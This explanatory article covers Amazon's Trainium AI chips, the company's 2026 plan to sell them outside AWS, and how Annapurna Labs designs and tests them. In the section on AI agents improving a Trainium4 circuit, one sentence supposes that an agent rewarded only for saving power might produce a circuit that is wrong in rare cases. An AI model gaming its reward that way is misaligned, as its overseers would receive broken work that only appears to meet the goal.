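# Amazon's plan to sell Trainium AI chips outside its own cloud

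## What is Trainium, and how does selling a chip differ from renting it?

Trainium is a family of chips that Amazon designs for training and running AI models. Amazon installs them in the data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud computing business. Customers can rent time on the chips over the internet but cannot yet buy them. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, confirmed a plan to sell the chips directly to customers from late 2027, as TechSpot reported in *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026).

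### What an AI accelerator does

Trainium is an AI accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models quickly. Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs are also accelerators.

The arithmetic is simple, but there is an enormous amount of it. A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. It reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer turns it into a row of numbers, multiplies that row by large grids of the model's weights, adds up the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers. An ordinary processor can do this, but slowly, because it uses much of its circuitry to support many different jobs. An accelerator uses most of its circuitry to multiply and add whole grids at once. One Trainium3 chip can do up to about 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on low-precision numbers, according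 to AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

Accelerators do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets the model's weights. The software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict each next token, measures how wrong the prediction was, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and training a large model can occupy the same machines for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. The weights no longer change, and each answer takes little computation, but the work continues as long as people use the model.

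Inference has two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the whole prompt, and in decode it generates the answer one token at a time. Prefill requires heavy computation, while decode requires constant traffic between the chip and the memory that holds the model (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). A chip that computes quickly can therefore still generate answers slowly if its memory cannot keep up.

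### Why AI companies link thousands of chips

The first reason is memory. Amazon released its own model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026, and *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) gives its size as 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 1,100 gigabytes. A Trainium3 chip has 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an accelerator that holds the model and supplies the accelerator with data. Holding Ergo therefore takes eight chips, with little room left for users' conversations. Training needs several times more memory because the software must also store each parameter's latest correction and a running record of earlier ones.

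Training a large model on one chip would also take too long. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, and Ergo uses only 55 billion of its parameters for any one token. If such a model were trained on, say, 20 trillion tokens, it would take about 6.6 septillion operations (66 followed by 23 zeros). One Trainium3 chip at full speed would need more than 80 years to finish, while ten thousand chips in perfect coordination would need about three days.

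Chips training a model together must keep exchanging partial results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for another. Amazon concedes that past some point a bigger cluster no longer trains a model faster. The links between chips therefore matter nearly as much as the chips themselves. Amazon links Trainium chips closely enough to work as one machine in groups it calls UltraServers, which hold up to 144 chips in the Trainium3 version. AWS then joins many UltraServers into clusters. It connected more than 500,000 Trainium2 chips in one such cluster, Project Rainier, for Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

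"Selling a chip" is a rather loose phrase, because a company that wants to train or serve a large model needs racks of accelerators, along with the switches, cables, ordinary processors and software that make them work together.

### Trainium, Graviton and Nitro

Trainium comes from Annapurna Labs, the chip design group that Amazon bought in 2015. In *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia*, Erlichman (2026) describes three families of chips from the group, and Trainium is the one for AI.

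Graviton is a general-purpose processor used to run websites, databases and business software, and it competes with processors from Intel and AMD. It also supports Trainium chips in AI servers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator, competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, the largest Trainium3 UltraServer consists of 36 smaller servers, each with four Trainium3 chips and one Graviton.

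Nitro, the least visible of the three, is a set of chips and software that handles networking, storage and security in AWS servers, leaving the main processor free for the customer's work. Dotson notes that every server in Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), the AWS service for renting computers, runs on Nitro. That includes the servers with Trainium chips.

Amazon has announced four generations of Trainium, as well as a variant of the third.

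| Chip | Announced | Available to rent | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium (first) | December 1, 2020 | October 10, 2022 | Training |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 3, 2024 | Training and inference |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2, 2025 | Training and inference |
| Trainium3SR (variant) | December 1, 2026 | Limited preview since December 1, 2026 | Faster inference |
| Trainium4 | December 2025 | Expected in the second half of 2027 | Training and inference |

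Some accounts date the first Trainium to 2020, when Amazon announced it, and others to 2022, when it became generally available, meaning that any AWS customer could rent it. Jassy, who then ran AWS, announced the chip on December 1, 2020, according to AIwire's *At AWS re:Invent 2020, AWS Unveils Habana Gaudi AI Chips* (2020). *With Trainium Chip, AWS Lowers Cost Barrier to Machine Learning Training* (Waters, 2020) reported that week that the release would come in 2021, but only a preview came that year, according to Data Center Dynamics' *AWS makes Trainium EC2 instances generally available*. General availability followed on October 10, 2022, when Amazon (2022) described the new servers as "purpose built" for training.

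The next two generations each took about a year to get from announcement to customers. Amazon introduced Trainium2 in *AWS Graviton4 is the most powerful and energy-efficient AWS processor to date* (2023) and made it available in December 2024. Amazon's *AWS Trainium2 instances now generally available* (2024) also announced Trainium3, which arrived twelve months later. Trainium4 will take longer. AWS announced it in December 2025, and *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS chief executive Matt Garman now expects the first UltraServers in the second half of 2027. The first Trainium also missed the year AWS had given for it, which is weak evidence about the target for outside sales but a reason to treat late 2027 as tentative.

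When the first Trainium appeared, Amazon already had a separate chip for inference, called Inferentia, and AI Business' *AWS reveals Trainium chip and adds Intel's Habana* presented the two as complements. Amazon has offered Trainium for both training and inference since the second generation, so the name is now a little misleading. The newest member of the family, Trainium3SR, is designed entirely for inference and pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that takes over decode. AWS calls Trainium3 its "fourth-generation AI chip" although it is the third Trainium, presumably because the count includes Inferentia.

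### Renting a chip and buying one

Take a company that wants a thousand Trainium chips to train a model.

When a company rents Trainium chips, Amazon has already paid for them, put up the building, secured the electricity and wired the racks together. The company opens an AWS account, picks a type of server, loads its software remotely and pays for what it uses. AWS first offered Trainium with no minimum commitment or upfront fee, according to insideHPC's *AWS announces GA of EC2 Trn1 instances for ML model training* (2022). AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024) describes fixed-period reservations for Trainium2, called Capacity Blocks. If a chip fails, AWS replaces it. When the company finishes training, it stops paying, and AWS looks for another customer.

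If the company buys, it owns the machines and needs a data centre with enough power and cooling to run them, as well as staff to install and maintain the racks. Amazon might well provide a warranty or a repair contract, as hardware sellers often do, but the buyer pays for the electricity and bears the cost of any hours the machines sit idle. The buyer also has to decide what to do with the machines once the model is ready.

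A sale also transfers control over access. When it rents out chips, AWS decides who may open an account and on what terms, and it can shut out a customer who breaks them. It does this without looking at the customer's work. Dotson reports that AWS designed Nitro so that even Amazon's employees cannot reach customers' data. After a sale, the owner decides who uses the machines and for what, and could in principle resell them. Amazon would keep any rights written into the contract, and some influence from supplying the software updates.

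Hardware installed in a customer's data centre can still be part of an AWS service rather than a sale. Since December 2025, AWS has offered AI Factories, for which the customer provides the building and power, and AWS provides AI systems with Trainium chips, Nvidia chips or both (ETCentric, *Amazon Rolls Out New AI Chips, UltraServers and AI Factories*, 2025). An outside sale goes further by putting the hardware in a data centre that AWS does not run.

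The largest difference for Amazon may be when it gets its money. When Amazon rents out a chip, it must pay for the chip before it earns any rent, whereas a seller gets its money back around the time of delivery, or earlier if the buyer pays a deposit. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy expects Amazon to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, largely to build AI data centres, and that he says the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or roughly 6,200 a day. Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion for the twelve months to September 2026, meaning that its operations brought in that much less than it spent on property and equipment. It attributed the change mainly to higher equipment purchases, chiefly for AI.

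The remaining risk is that the chip loses value quickly. Accelerators improve fast, and a better one lowers what customers will pay to rent an old one. Suppose, in a made-up example, that a rack costs Amazon $1 million to make and earns $300,000 a year in rent, after running costs, for five years. Amazon collects $1.5 million and makes a profit of $500,000. If a much better chip comes out after two years and the rent halves, Amazon collects $1.05 million and its profit falls to $50,000. Had it sold the rack for $1.3 million at the start, it would have made $300,000 in either case. A buyer who put the rack to the same use would have gained $200,000 if the rent held steady, or lost $250,000 if it halved.

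Selling a chip brings a more certain profit than renting it out, but a smaller possible one. In practice, the two differ less in risk than this suggests, because a customer who signs a long rental contract takes on part of the risk without owning the chip. Buyers who expect a chip to age fast will also offer less for it, which leaves the seller with some of the risk.

### Why Nvidia is a merchant seller and Amazon has not been one

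People in the chip industry call Nvidia a merchant seller because it sells its chips to other companies, which install them and use them as they like. The term doesn't depend on who manufactures the chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes both Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

AWS is also an Nvidia customer. Haranas reports Garman's claim that AWS has "the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs" and plans to add 2 million more over the next two years. AWS rents these out alongside Trainium, so customers can use either without leaving Amazon's cloud. Jander's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* quotes an interview in which Garman said that some jobs suit Trainium best and others suit Nvidia's GPUs, and that AWS wants to offer both.

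Amazon made its own chips to improve that rental business, which it could do without selling them. When Jassy introduced Trainium in 2020, he said AWS wanted to keep lowering the price of training for a given performance and would have to invest in its own chips to do so, Waters reported. A merchant seller adds its profit to the price of every chip, and Xie and colleagues describe the markups of Amazon's merchant competitors as "huge". When AWS installs a Trainium chip in place of a bought accelerator, it avoids that markup and can keep the savings or pass some on as lower rent.

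Not selling the chips also kept the engineering simpler, because Annapurna could design for one customer, whose buildings, networks and repair crews it knew. Renting also benefits AWS commercially by keeping customers in its cloud. Garman says customers prefer to run their accelerators in the same place as the rest of their computing and data, and AWS charges for that computing and storage too. A company that puts Trainium racks in its own data centre might not buy those other services from AWS.

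## What did Amazon say in June 2026, and what has it committed to since?

In June 2026 Peter DeSantis, Amazon's head of AI, told Bloomberg that the company had begun talks about selling its AI chips for use in other companies' data centres. Jassy had raised the possibility in April, and in October he set a target of late 2027. By early December Amazon had still not announced a buyer or a price.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker and setting | What Amazon said about outside sales |
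|---|---|---|
| April 9 | Jassy, annual letter to shareholders | "Quite possible" in the future |
| June 18 | DeSantis, interview with Bloomberg in Paris | Talks have begun |
| June 18 | Amazon, comment to TechCrunch | Talks are at an early stage |
| July 30 | Jassy, call with investors on second-quarter results | "A real chance", with no date |
| October 29 | Jassy, call with investors on third-quarter results | Amazon intends to start late in 2027 |
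| November 29 | DeSantis and colleagues, feature by Bloomberg | Complete systems will come first, and tests are under way |

### The April letter

In his letter to shareholders, published on April 9, Jassy wrote that demand for Amazon's chips was so strong that it was "quite possible we'll sell racks of them to third parties in the future". Just before that, he estimated that the chip business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold its chips as other chip companies do.

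Jassy wrote in the same passage that Trainium2 had largely sold out, Trainium3 was nearly fully subscribed, and customers had already reserved a significant part of Trainium4, which was then about 18 months from broad availability. Elsewhere in the letter, he said two large customers had asked for all of AWS's Graviton capacity for 2026, but AWS refused because other customers needed it. Since a shortage gives Amazon little reason to look for more buyers, Jassy seems to have meant the sentence mainly as a sign of how much customers wanted the chips.

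He did not say which chips Amazon might sell. The passage covers Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, and "them" could mean any of the three. But even in April he was talking about racks, which are whole cabinets of connected machines, rather than loose chips that a customer would build into its own servers.

Bloomberg reported on the letter the same day in *Amazon Is Considering Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). "Considering" is a little stronger than Jassy's wording, because an executive can call something quite possible before anyone in the company has started work on it. The Next Web (2026) singled out Jassy's sentence as perhaps the most consequential signal on chips in the letter, which was a sound judgment in hindsight.

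Google was further along at that point. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that Google would begin delivering TPUs to a select group of customers for their own data centres (Ranasinghe, 2026, *Amazon To Sell Its Custom AI Chips For Data Centers*).

### DeSantis's interview in June

The next statement came ten weeks later, from DeSantis. ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report, describes him as a senior vice-president responsible for AI, chip design and quantum computing.

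Bloomberg interviewed him in Paris and published the story on June 18. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon in Talks to Sell Chips in Bid to Undercut Nvidia* (2026), he said that Amazon had begun discussions, but he declined to name potential customers. The statement that talks had begun is Bloomberg's paraphrase, and his quoted words are vaguer. He said that Amazon sees AI infrastructure as "rapidly evolving" and is "constantly looking at ways to get to more customers".

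Amazon's own statement supports the paraphrase. TechCrunch's *Amazon hopes to challenge Nvidia more directly by selling its AI chips* (2026) reports that the company confirmed the talks but said they were in the early stages and stemmed from Jassy's April letter. "Stemmed from" could mean that customers contacted Amazon after reading the letter, or that Amazon used it to raise the subject with them. ServerNews takes it to mean that the talks began after the letter. If so, they were at most ten weeks old when DeSantis described them.

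In Ranasinghe's fuller account, DeSantis said that Trainium3 was "largely sold out" and that Amazon made the plan partly because demand for locally controlled computing was growing outside the United States. He said he was not worried that outside sales would take business from AWS. He also promoted Graviton, which Amazon had recently begun providing to Meta, and said that Amazon had added more Graviton chips to its systems over the previous three years than any other type.

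If customers had already taken most of the current chip, Trainium3, Amazon had little of it left to sell to anyone else. This suggests that either Amazon expected to have many more Trainium3 chips made or the talks were largely about Trainium4. DeSantis appears not to have said which, and the accounts of the interview mention no quantity, price or delivery date.

Reports differ on where DeSantis made the remarks. Curry (2026), in *Amazon in Talks to Sell Custom AI Chips*, reports that he said "rapidly evolving" at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, and ServerNews also reports that he disclosed the talks there. Bloomberg Law attributes the same words to the interview. Ranasinghe's account, which follows Bloomberg's closely, mentions VivaTech only in connection with a different remark, that European calls to rely less on American technology had not hurt AWS.

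Bloomberg's account is more reliable because it conducted the interview. ServerNews names Bloomberg as its source, and Curry's quotation matches Bloomberg's word for word, so neither report is good evidence of a separate speech. DeSantis probably went to Paris for VivaTech and discussed chip sales only with Bloomberg's reporter. If so, the June news came from an interview answer that Amazon later confirmed, not from a staged announcement.

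### How Amazon's shares moved on June 18

Amazon's shares had risen as much as 1.8% that day, to $241.82, by 11:06 a.m. in New York, Bloomberg Law reported. Their gain later grew to over 3%, with a high for the day of $245, according to Ranasinghe, or to nearly 3%, according to Asianet Newsable.

The figures are consistent. If $241.82 was a rise of 1.8%, the shares had closed at about $237.50 the day before, and $245 is 3.1% above that. The "over 3%" is therefore the gain at the day's high, and the shares may well have finished lower.

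The $7.50 rise in Amazon's share price added roughly $80 billion to the company's value. That estimate assumes about 11 billion shares, the number implied by Amazon's reported third-quarter profit of $20.7 billion, or $1.89 a share. The gain is large for a story that included no buyer, price or date, especially since Jassy had floated the idea in April, which is some reason to doubt that the story explains the whole rise.

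Bloomberg and Ranasinghe both attribute the gain to the news, and the timing fits, but shares also move with the market. If share prices in general had risen by 2% that day, Amazon's news would account for only about one percentage point of its gain. If the market had fallen, the effect of the news would have been larger than the gain itself.

Nvidia's shares are another useful comparison, because investors who expected Amazon to take sales from Nvidia would have had a reason to sell them. A fall in Nvidia's shares relative to those of other chip companies would suggest that investors expected this. If Amazon, Nvidia and the other chip makers all rose on the same day, that would look more like general enthusiasm for AI.

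Even with the market's influence removed, the share price move would measure only what investors expected that day, and they knew very little. It could show that they thought the talks were good for Amazon, but not that Amazon would find buyers or make money from them.

### The July call

Jassy returned to the subject on July 30, when Amazon discussed its second-quarter results with investors. His prepared remarks covered the growth of the chip business and the customers who use Trainium through AWS. Outside sales came up only when Brian Nowak, a Morgan Stanley analyst, asked when Amazon might start selling Trainium to other companies' data centres and how the return on that investment would compare with that of AWS's core business.

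Jassy answered neither part of the question, according to VectorShift's transcript. He said that a growing number of customers wanted Trainium chips "separate from our cloud" and that Amazon was "actively having those conversations and exploring". He added, "I expect there's a real chance we'll do that in the future."

Jassy went barely further than DeSantis had six weeks earlier. Amazon was still talking to customers and had not decided. Jassy added that interest was growing, and he confirmed the talks himself on a call where investors listen closely to a chief executive's wording. He left open Nowak's question about returns, which matters because every chip Amazon sells is one it cannot rent out.

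Chen (2026), in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*, describes the call as the first time Jassy had indicated that Amazon might sell Trainium to data centres it does not operate. The April letter had already raised the sale of racks to third parties, so Chen's description is accurate only in the narrow sense that the letter's sentence about those sales did not name Trainium.

### The October target

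Three months later, Jassy said that customers kept encouraging Amazon to make Trainium available outside AWS, and he gave a date: "We intend to do so late in 2027" (EconoTimes, *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027*, 2026). He said this on the call about third-quarter results, which Amazon released on October 29, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a report by 鲍 (2026) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

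Jassy now stated an intention and gave a date, whereas in July he had spoken only of a chance. *Amazon Says It Will Start Selling Its AI Chips to Other Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) called the date a "public deadline", which is too strong for what he said. A company that misses a deadline in a contract may owe its customer money, but Amazon could miss this date and owe nobody anything, at least until it signs contracts. At the start of the July call, Dave Fildes, Amazon's head of investor relations, had given the usual warning that the executives' comments reflected their views on that day only and that results could differ materially. Such warnings cover statements like a target for late 2027.

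Missing the date would still have consequences for Amazon. Jassy gave it to investors, who will ask about it every quarter. Customers planning data centres for 2028 may also delay orders for other chips while they wait to see what Amazon offers.

"Available outside of AWS" is vaguer than "sell", the word used in the April letter. It could cover a lease or another arrangement in which Amazon keeps ownership of the racks. According to TechSpot's account of the later Bloomberg feature, though, Amazon plans to sell the chips directly and ship them to customers' own data centres.

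TechSpot also reports that Jassy described the plan on the October call as a multibillion-dollar business. That could mean outside sales of $2 billion a year or $50 billion. The lower figure would be barely noticeable in Amazon's accounts, since the company's sales averaged about $2.2 billion a day in the third quarter.

The target falls close to Trainium4's arrival. Eighteen months from Jassy's April letter is October 2027, which fits Garman's later forecast for the first Trainium4 machines. Amazon has not said that Trainium4 is the chip it will sell outside its cloud. If it is, any delay to the chip would probably delay outside sales too, and outside buyers would compete for supply with AWS customers who reserved theirs long before.

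It is also unclear what would count as meeting the target. On December 2, 2025, AWS announced that Trainium3 was available, but according to Jassy's letter, it began shipping at the start of 2026. If Amazon uses "available" as loosely again, it could take its first outside orders in December 2027, deliver the first racks in 2028 and reasonably claim to have kept to its plan.

This time the shares fell more than 7% in after-hours trading on October 29, according to Bishop (2026), in *AWS growth hits 39%, its fastest in nearly five years*. They fell when Amazon released its results, before the call on which Jassy gave the date. D'Innocenzio attributes the fall to worries about Amazon's core operations and the cash it was spending on AI, after results below analysts' expectations and a cautious holiday sales forecast. The fall is therefore not evidence that investors disliked the chip plan.

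The chip plan was also a minor part of the evening's news. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) led with Jassy's prediction that Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, could grow as large as EC2.

### What has followed, and what Amazon has not disclosed

On November 29 Bloomberg published a feature on Amazon's chips, and TechSpot summarised it the next day. The feature contains the best evidence so far that Amazon is preparing to sell, because it describes work already under way. Two senior engineers, Nafea Bshara and Ron Diamant, are leading tests of Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build, and are checking whether the chips work with different types of networking equipment. The first products will be ready-to-use systems, and sales of Graviton could follow.

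EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) describes the test sites slightly differently, as facilities that Amazon does not operate. This matters because AWS can run its own machines, with its own staff, in a building another company built. A test in a data centre that someone else operates is much closer to what a buyer would face. EconoTimes agrees that Amazon plans an integrated package rather than separate chips.

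DeSantis has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's business with large companies, to work out a sales strategy. This suggests Amazon has moved beyond exploring the idea, which is how Jassy described it in July. In June, DeSantis spoke about finding more customers, but in November he told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough chips from TSMC.

DeSantis sounded more confident in other ways too. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, has said that chips could become the company's fourth "pillar", alongside Prime, the online marketplace and AWS. DeSantis said that Bezos "might be saying out loud what I think we've been saying more quietly". These remarks express an ambition but don't commit Amazon to anything.

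On December 7 EconoTimes reported that Amazon's official announcement had given no price, named customers, exact launch date or system specifications. Ehsan had argued in October that the terms Amazon left out might matter more than the ones it announced, and that still seems right. Nobody can tell whether a Trainium rack will be cheaper to own than an Nvidia one without a price, and buyers cannot start designing a building for the racks until they know how much power each one draws and how to cool it.

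Named customers would be the clearest sign of progress. In June Amazon was talking to companies it would not identify, and in July it said more were interested, but being interested doesn't commit a company to buying. A signed order from even one well-known buyer would be stronger evidence of demand than any of Jassy's statements, particularly if the buyer had paid a deposit.

Amazon has disclosed less about the contract terms than about any other part of the plan. It has not said who would install and repair the machines, how long it would supply software updates, or whether an owner could resell the racks. It also has not said whether a buyer would have to commit to several generations of chips, or what would happen if TSMC could not make enough of them. Some of these terms may not exist yet. Clayville, whose job is to develop the sales strategy, had only recently started in the role when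 Bloomberg's feature appeared, about a year before the first systems are due.

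## Who designs Trainium, and what is done in the Austin lab?

Annapurna Labs designs Trainium, with engineers in Israel, the United States and Canada. Much of the work on the AI chips happens at its lab in Austin, Texas, where engineers also build and test the boards, servers and racks for them. TSMC makes the chips at its factories in Taiwan.

### How Amazon came to design chips

Nafea Bshara co-founded Annapurna in Israel in 2011. He is now one of the two engineers leading tests of Trainium in data centres that AWS did not build. AWS worked with Annapurna before buying it. According to Amazon's account of the lab, the two companies together developed Nitro and its hypervisor, the software that divides one server among several customers.

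Amazon bought Annapurna in January 2015 for a reported $350 million. Erlichman writes that the deal barely made the news. At its 2026 rate, Amazon spends more than that on capital projects each day.

Nitro was a sensible place to start. A hypervisor traditionally runs on the same processor as the customers' programs, and a cloud company can't rent out the processor time the hypervisor uses. If the hypervisor used a tenth of the processor time, a company with a million servers would lose the equivalent of 100,000 of them. Nitro moved this work to separate chips, and AWS had so many servers that designing the chips cost very little per server.

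Graviton followed in 2018. It was a bigger job because it had to serve as a server's main processor, but Annapurna could build it around core designs licensed from the British company Arm. By late 2024 AWS had more than 2 million Graviton chips in its data centres, according to Ali Saidi, an AWS engineer interviewed for SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s secretive AI weapon* (2024).

The AI chips, Inferentia and Trainium, were Annapurna's third product line. Rami Sinno, who was AWS's director of silicon engineering at the time of that visit, had come from Arm and recruited the Trainium team in secret. He said the team designed the architecture from scratch. The analyst Patrick Moorhead said in Futurum Group's *AWS Chip Lab Tour* that the second Inferentia and the first Trainium are the same chip, programmed and packaged differently. That helps explain how Amazon could later offer Trainium for both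 training and inference.

### The Austin lab and the other sites

Erlichman spent a day in the Austin lab for a profile published in June 2026. From outside, it looked like any corporate office. Inside, he found engineers at workstations, whiteboards covered in diagrams, and rigs for testing prototype chips. He saw no clean rooms, the dust-free spaces that chip factories need because a single speck can ruin a circuit.

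SiliconANGLE reported in 2024 that Annapurna's largest lab is in Tel Aviv and that some staff work in Toronto. Moorhead also named Cupertino, in California, as a key site for developing the chips. Engineers in Israel do most of the hardware design for Graviton, while those in Austin concentrate on its software. For Trainium, Austin has both hardware and software engineers, but it is less clear how the sites divide the design of the chip's circuits.

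In 2024 the Austin lab had two rooms, at opposite ends of one floor. Engineers tested nearly finished products in the Quiet Lab, where they left chips and boards connected so that colleagues in Canada and Israel could run diagnostics remotely. The Loud Lab held newer projects, and its cooling fans were so noisy that visitors needed earplugs. The equipment included 3D printers and hand-held rotary tools, and a reporter thought parts of the lab looked like a hobbyist's workshop.

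This equipment lets the engineers change a board or a bracket themselves instead of ordering a new one and waiting. Sinno said speed mattered because AI was changing quickly. If the team took five years to deliver a server, he said, AI workloads might have moved on by two generations.

### From a specification to a working server

Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, told Amazon that his team had reversed the usual order of designing a chip first and then fitting it into a system. "We first designed the full system", he said, and the team then worked backwards to specify the chip.

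Suppose, as a made-up example of working backwards, that a rack can draw 100 kilowatts and its fans, switches and ordinary processors need 30 of them. If the designers want 64 accelerators in the rack, each can use about 1,100 watts. If they want 128, each gets about 550 watts, and the team has to decide whether twice as many slower chips would run a large model better. Memory, cooling and the links between chips impose similar limits. Sinno told Semafor that power efficiency "permeates everything we do".

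The specification also depends on a prediction of what AI models will look like when the chip arrives, a year or more later. Amazon says it designs its chips "in lockstep with the teams building frontier AI models", which should make that prediction more reliable. A chip tailored to today's models can still perform poorly if researchers change how they build models.

Next, engineers describe the circuits in a specialised programming language and test the design before any chip is made. They can use a simulator, a program that calculates how each part of the circuit would behave, or an emulator, a machine that imitates the circuit in reprogrammable hardware. Emulators are much faster than simulators but far slower than a real chip.

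Saidi told SiliconANGLE that for Graviton, for example, his team runs a virtual machine, the kind of software-based computer AWS rents to customers, on an emulated processor connected to a real Nitro card. This lets the engineers check whether the new processor works with the rest of an AWS server. The Trainium team also writes its software while the chip is in development. Laura Sharpless, a software engineering manager, told Amazon that engineers test the two together and use the results to weigh design trade-offs.

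When the design is finished, Annapurna sends it to TSMC, a step chip engineers call tape-out. TSMC makes a set of masks, which work like stencils, and uses them to build up the circuits layer by layer on discs of silicon. This takes months. An engineer can correct a mistake before tape-out by editing the design, but correcting it afterwards may require new masks and another long wait, unless the software can work around it.

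The first samples go to the lab, where engineers switch them on and check that they behave as the simulations predicted. Erlichman's co-host, Caroline Lesley, asked Kris King, the lab's director, about small dots on one of the chips. The dots were voltage probes, test points that engineers use to check the flow of electricity through the chip.

The probes matter because an accelerator runs at a very low voltage and draws a very large current. A chip that uses 1,000 watts at 0.8 volts draws 1,250 amps. At that current, a resistance of one ten-thousandth of an ohm in the power path would lower the voltage by 0.125 volts, or about 16%. The affected part of the chip might then make errors that look like faults in its logic or software, and an engineer who measured only the supply to the board would miss the cause.

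Engineers also vary the voltage and temperature to find when a chip stops working properly. Amazon says they test the chip alone, then the board, then the whole server. A chip that passes alone can still fail on a board that delivers power unevenly, or in a server where neighbouring chips heat it.

SiliconANGLE reported that AWS had taken chips from planning to a development data centre within weeks. That period can't include design and manufacture, since manufacturing at TSMC alone takes months and AWS has spent about a year and a half on each generation of Graviton. The weeks were probably counted from the arrival of the first samples.

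Once the samples pass and TSMC begins volume production, AWS uses robots to assemble servers containing Trainium, Graviton and Nitro chips, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from AWS's annual conference, re:Invent. The robots build more servers an hour, and more of those servers pass inspection the first time. AWS also said it had increased deployment of Trainium3 30% faster than that of Trainium2.

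*Amazon bets on Texas and custom Trainium chips to challenge Nvidia* (TRT World, 2026) reports that an AFP reporter who visited Austin in early 2026 saw engineers checking complete machines before delivery. They were running UltraServers, each with 144 Trainium chips, to test how long the chips would last. Electronic parts with hidden defects tend to fail early, so a long run under load catches many of these parts before delivery.

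Mark Carroll, Annapurna's head of engineering, told AFP that a failure during training can force a customer to go back to an earlier point or even start again. Even if each chip failed only once in 50 years on average, a cluster of 500,000 would have about 27 failures a day. Halving the failure rate would prevent about 13 failures a day that would otherwise interrupt training or make the software switch to a spare.

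Testing continues after the hardware is in use because the software keeps changing. Chen and Patel (2026) report in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that the team behind Neuron, Amazon's software for programming Trainium, has up to 80,000 processor cores for automated quality control. Chen and Patel still ran into a few bugs when they tried Trainium3 racks for a couple of weeks.

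Carroll said the first Trainium took about 18 months to create and the second took nine, and that Annapurna was trying to keep up that pace. He must have been counting only part of the process, since Trainium2 became generally available just over a year after it was announced. Trainium4 will take longer than nine months by almost any measure, because Annapurna was already designing it when AFP visited, at least 16 months before the earliest date Garman now gives for the first machines.

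### AI agents in the design of Trainium4

At re:Invent in December 2026, AWS said it had improved one of Trainium4's circuits using AI agents, which plan a task and use software tools to carry it out. 凤凰网 reports that the agents ran hundreds of experiments on the circuit's power use in under a week and made the circuit 30% more energy-efficient. AWS said such work used to take months.

Engineers can build circuits for the same arithmetic in many ways, which leaves room for improvement. A transistor uses most of its energy when it switches, so two circuits that give the same answers can use quite different amounts of power. A designer can rearrange the logic so that fewer transistors switch, or shut off idle parts. Each change can affect the circuit's speed or size, and there are far more combinations than a team could try by hand.

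The agents worked in rounds, each time using what they had learned in earlier ones. They proposed changes to the circuit, and the system used formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a design, to reject any version that no longer worked correctly. Chip-design software then simulated the speed and power use of the remaining versions, and the best ones advanced.

The proofs matter because ordinary tests cannot cover every case. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a 32-bit running total has 2<sup>64</sup> possible inputs, and testing a billion of them a second would take more than 580 years. An agent rewarded only for saving power might find a circuit that saves power by giving a wrong answer in some rare case. With a proof, engineers can accept an unfamiliar design without first understanding every change.

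AWS named this work as one of the main reasons it raised its target for Trainium4 from six times Trainium3's computing performance to ten. The circuit's improvement can explain only part of that increase. Even if power were the only limit on performance and the whole chip became 30% more efficient, six times would become only 7.8 times, or about 8.6 if "30%" means that each operation uses 30% less energy. Much of the rest must come from the dozens of other changes AWS made to the architecture.

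Annapurna also uses agents to write software. According to Gilad (2026) in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*, Bshara admitted that Amazon's engineers had reached a "dead end" and described how the team had used AI coding agents to build two management tools that significantly improved the chip's performance. Chen and Patel also credit coding agents with helping the Neuron team progress quickly.

Agents could make Annapurna's pace less dependent on the number of engineers it can hire, which would help it against a larger rival like Nvidia. But Nvidia can also use agents, and faster design does not shorten the months a chip spends at TSMC.

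### The reorganisation of December 2025

Annapurna belonged to Amazon's cloud business for its first decade at the company. On December 17, 2025, Jassy announced that it would join a new organisation under DeSantis, along with Amazon's quantum computing research and the team that develops its Nova AI models, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Names New AI Chief Amid Battle to Take on Tech Rivals* (2025). DeSantis would report to Jassy. Garman stayed in charge of AWS, which remained by far the main user of the chips.

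Little changed for the engineers. In a message to staff that Amazon published, Jassy wrote that DeSantis had led the purchase of Annapurna in 2015 and was still managing the team ten years later. DeSantis had also run EC2 when it launched in 2006 and later all of AWS's data centres, so he knew AWS, the chip group's main customer, about as well as anyone.

Xie and colleagues think the plan for outside sales began with the reorganisation. They argue that Annapurna is now separate from AWS, with its own profit and loss, and can therefore act as a chip seller.

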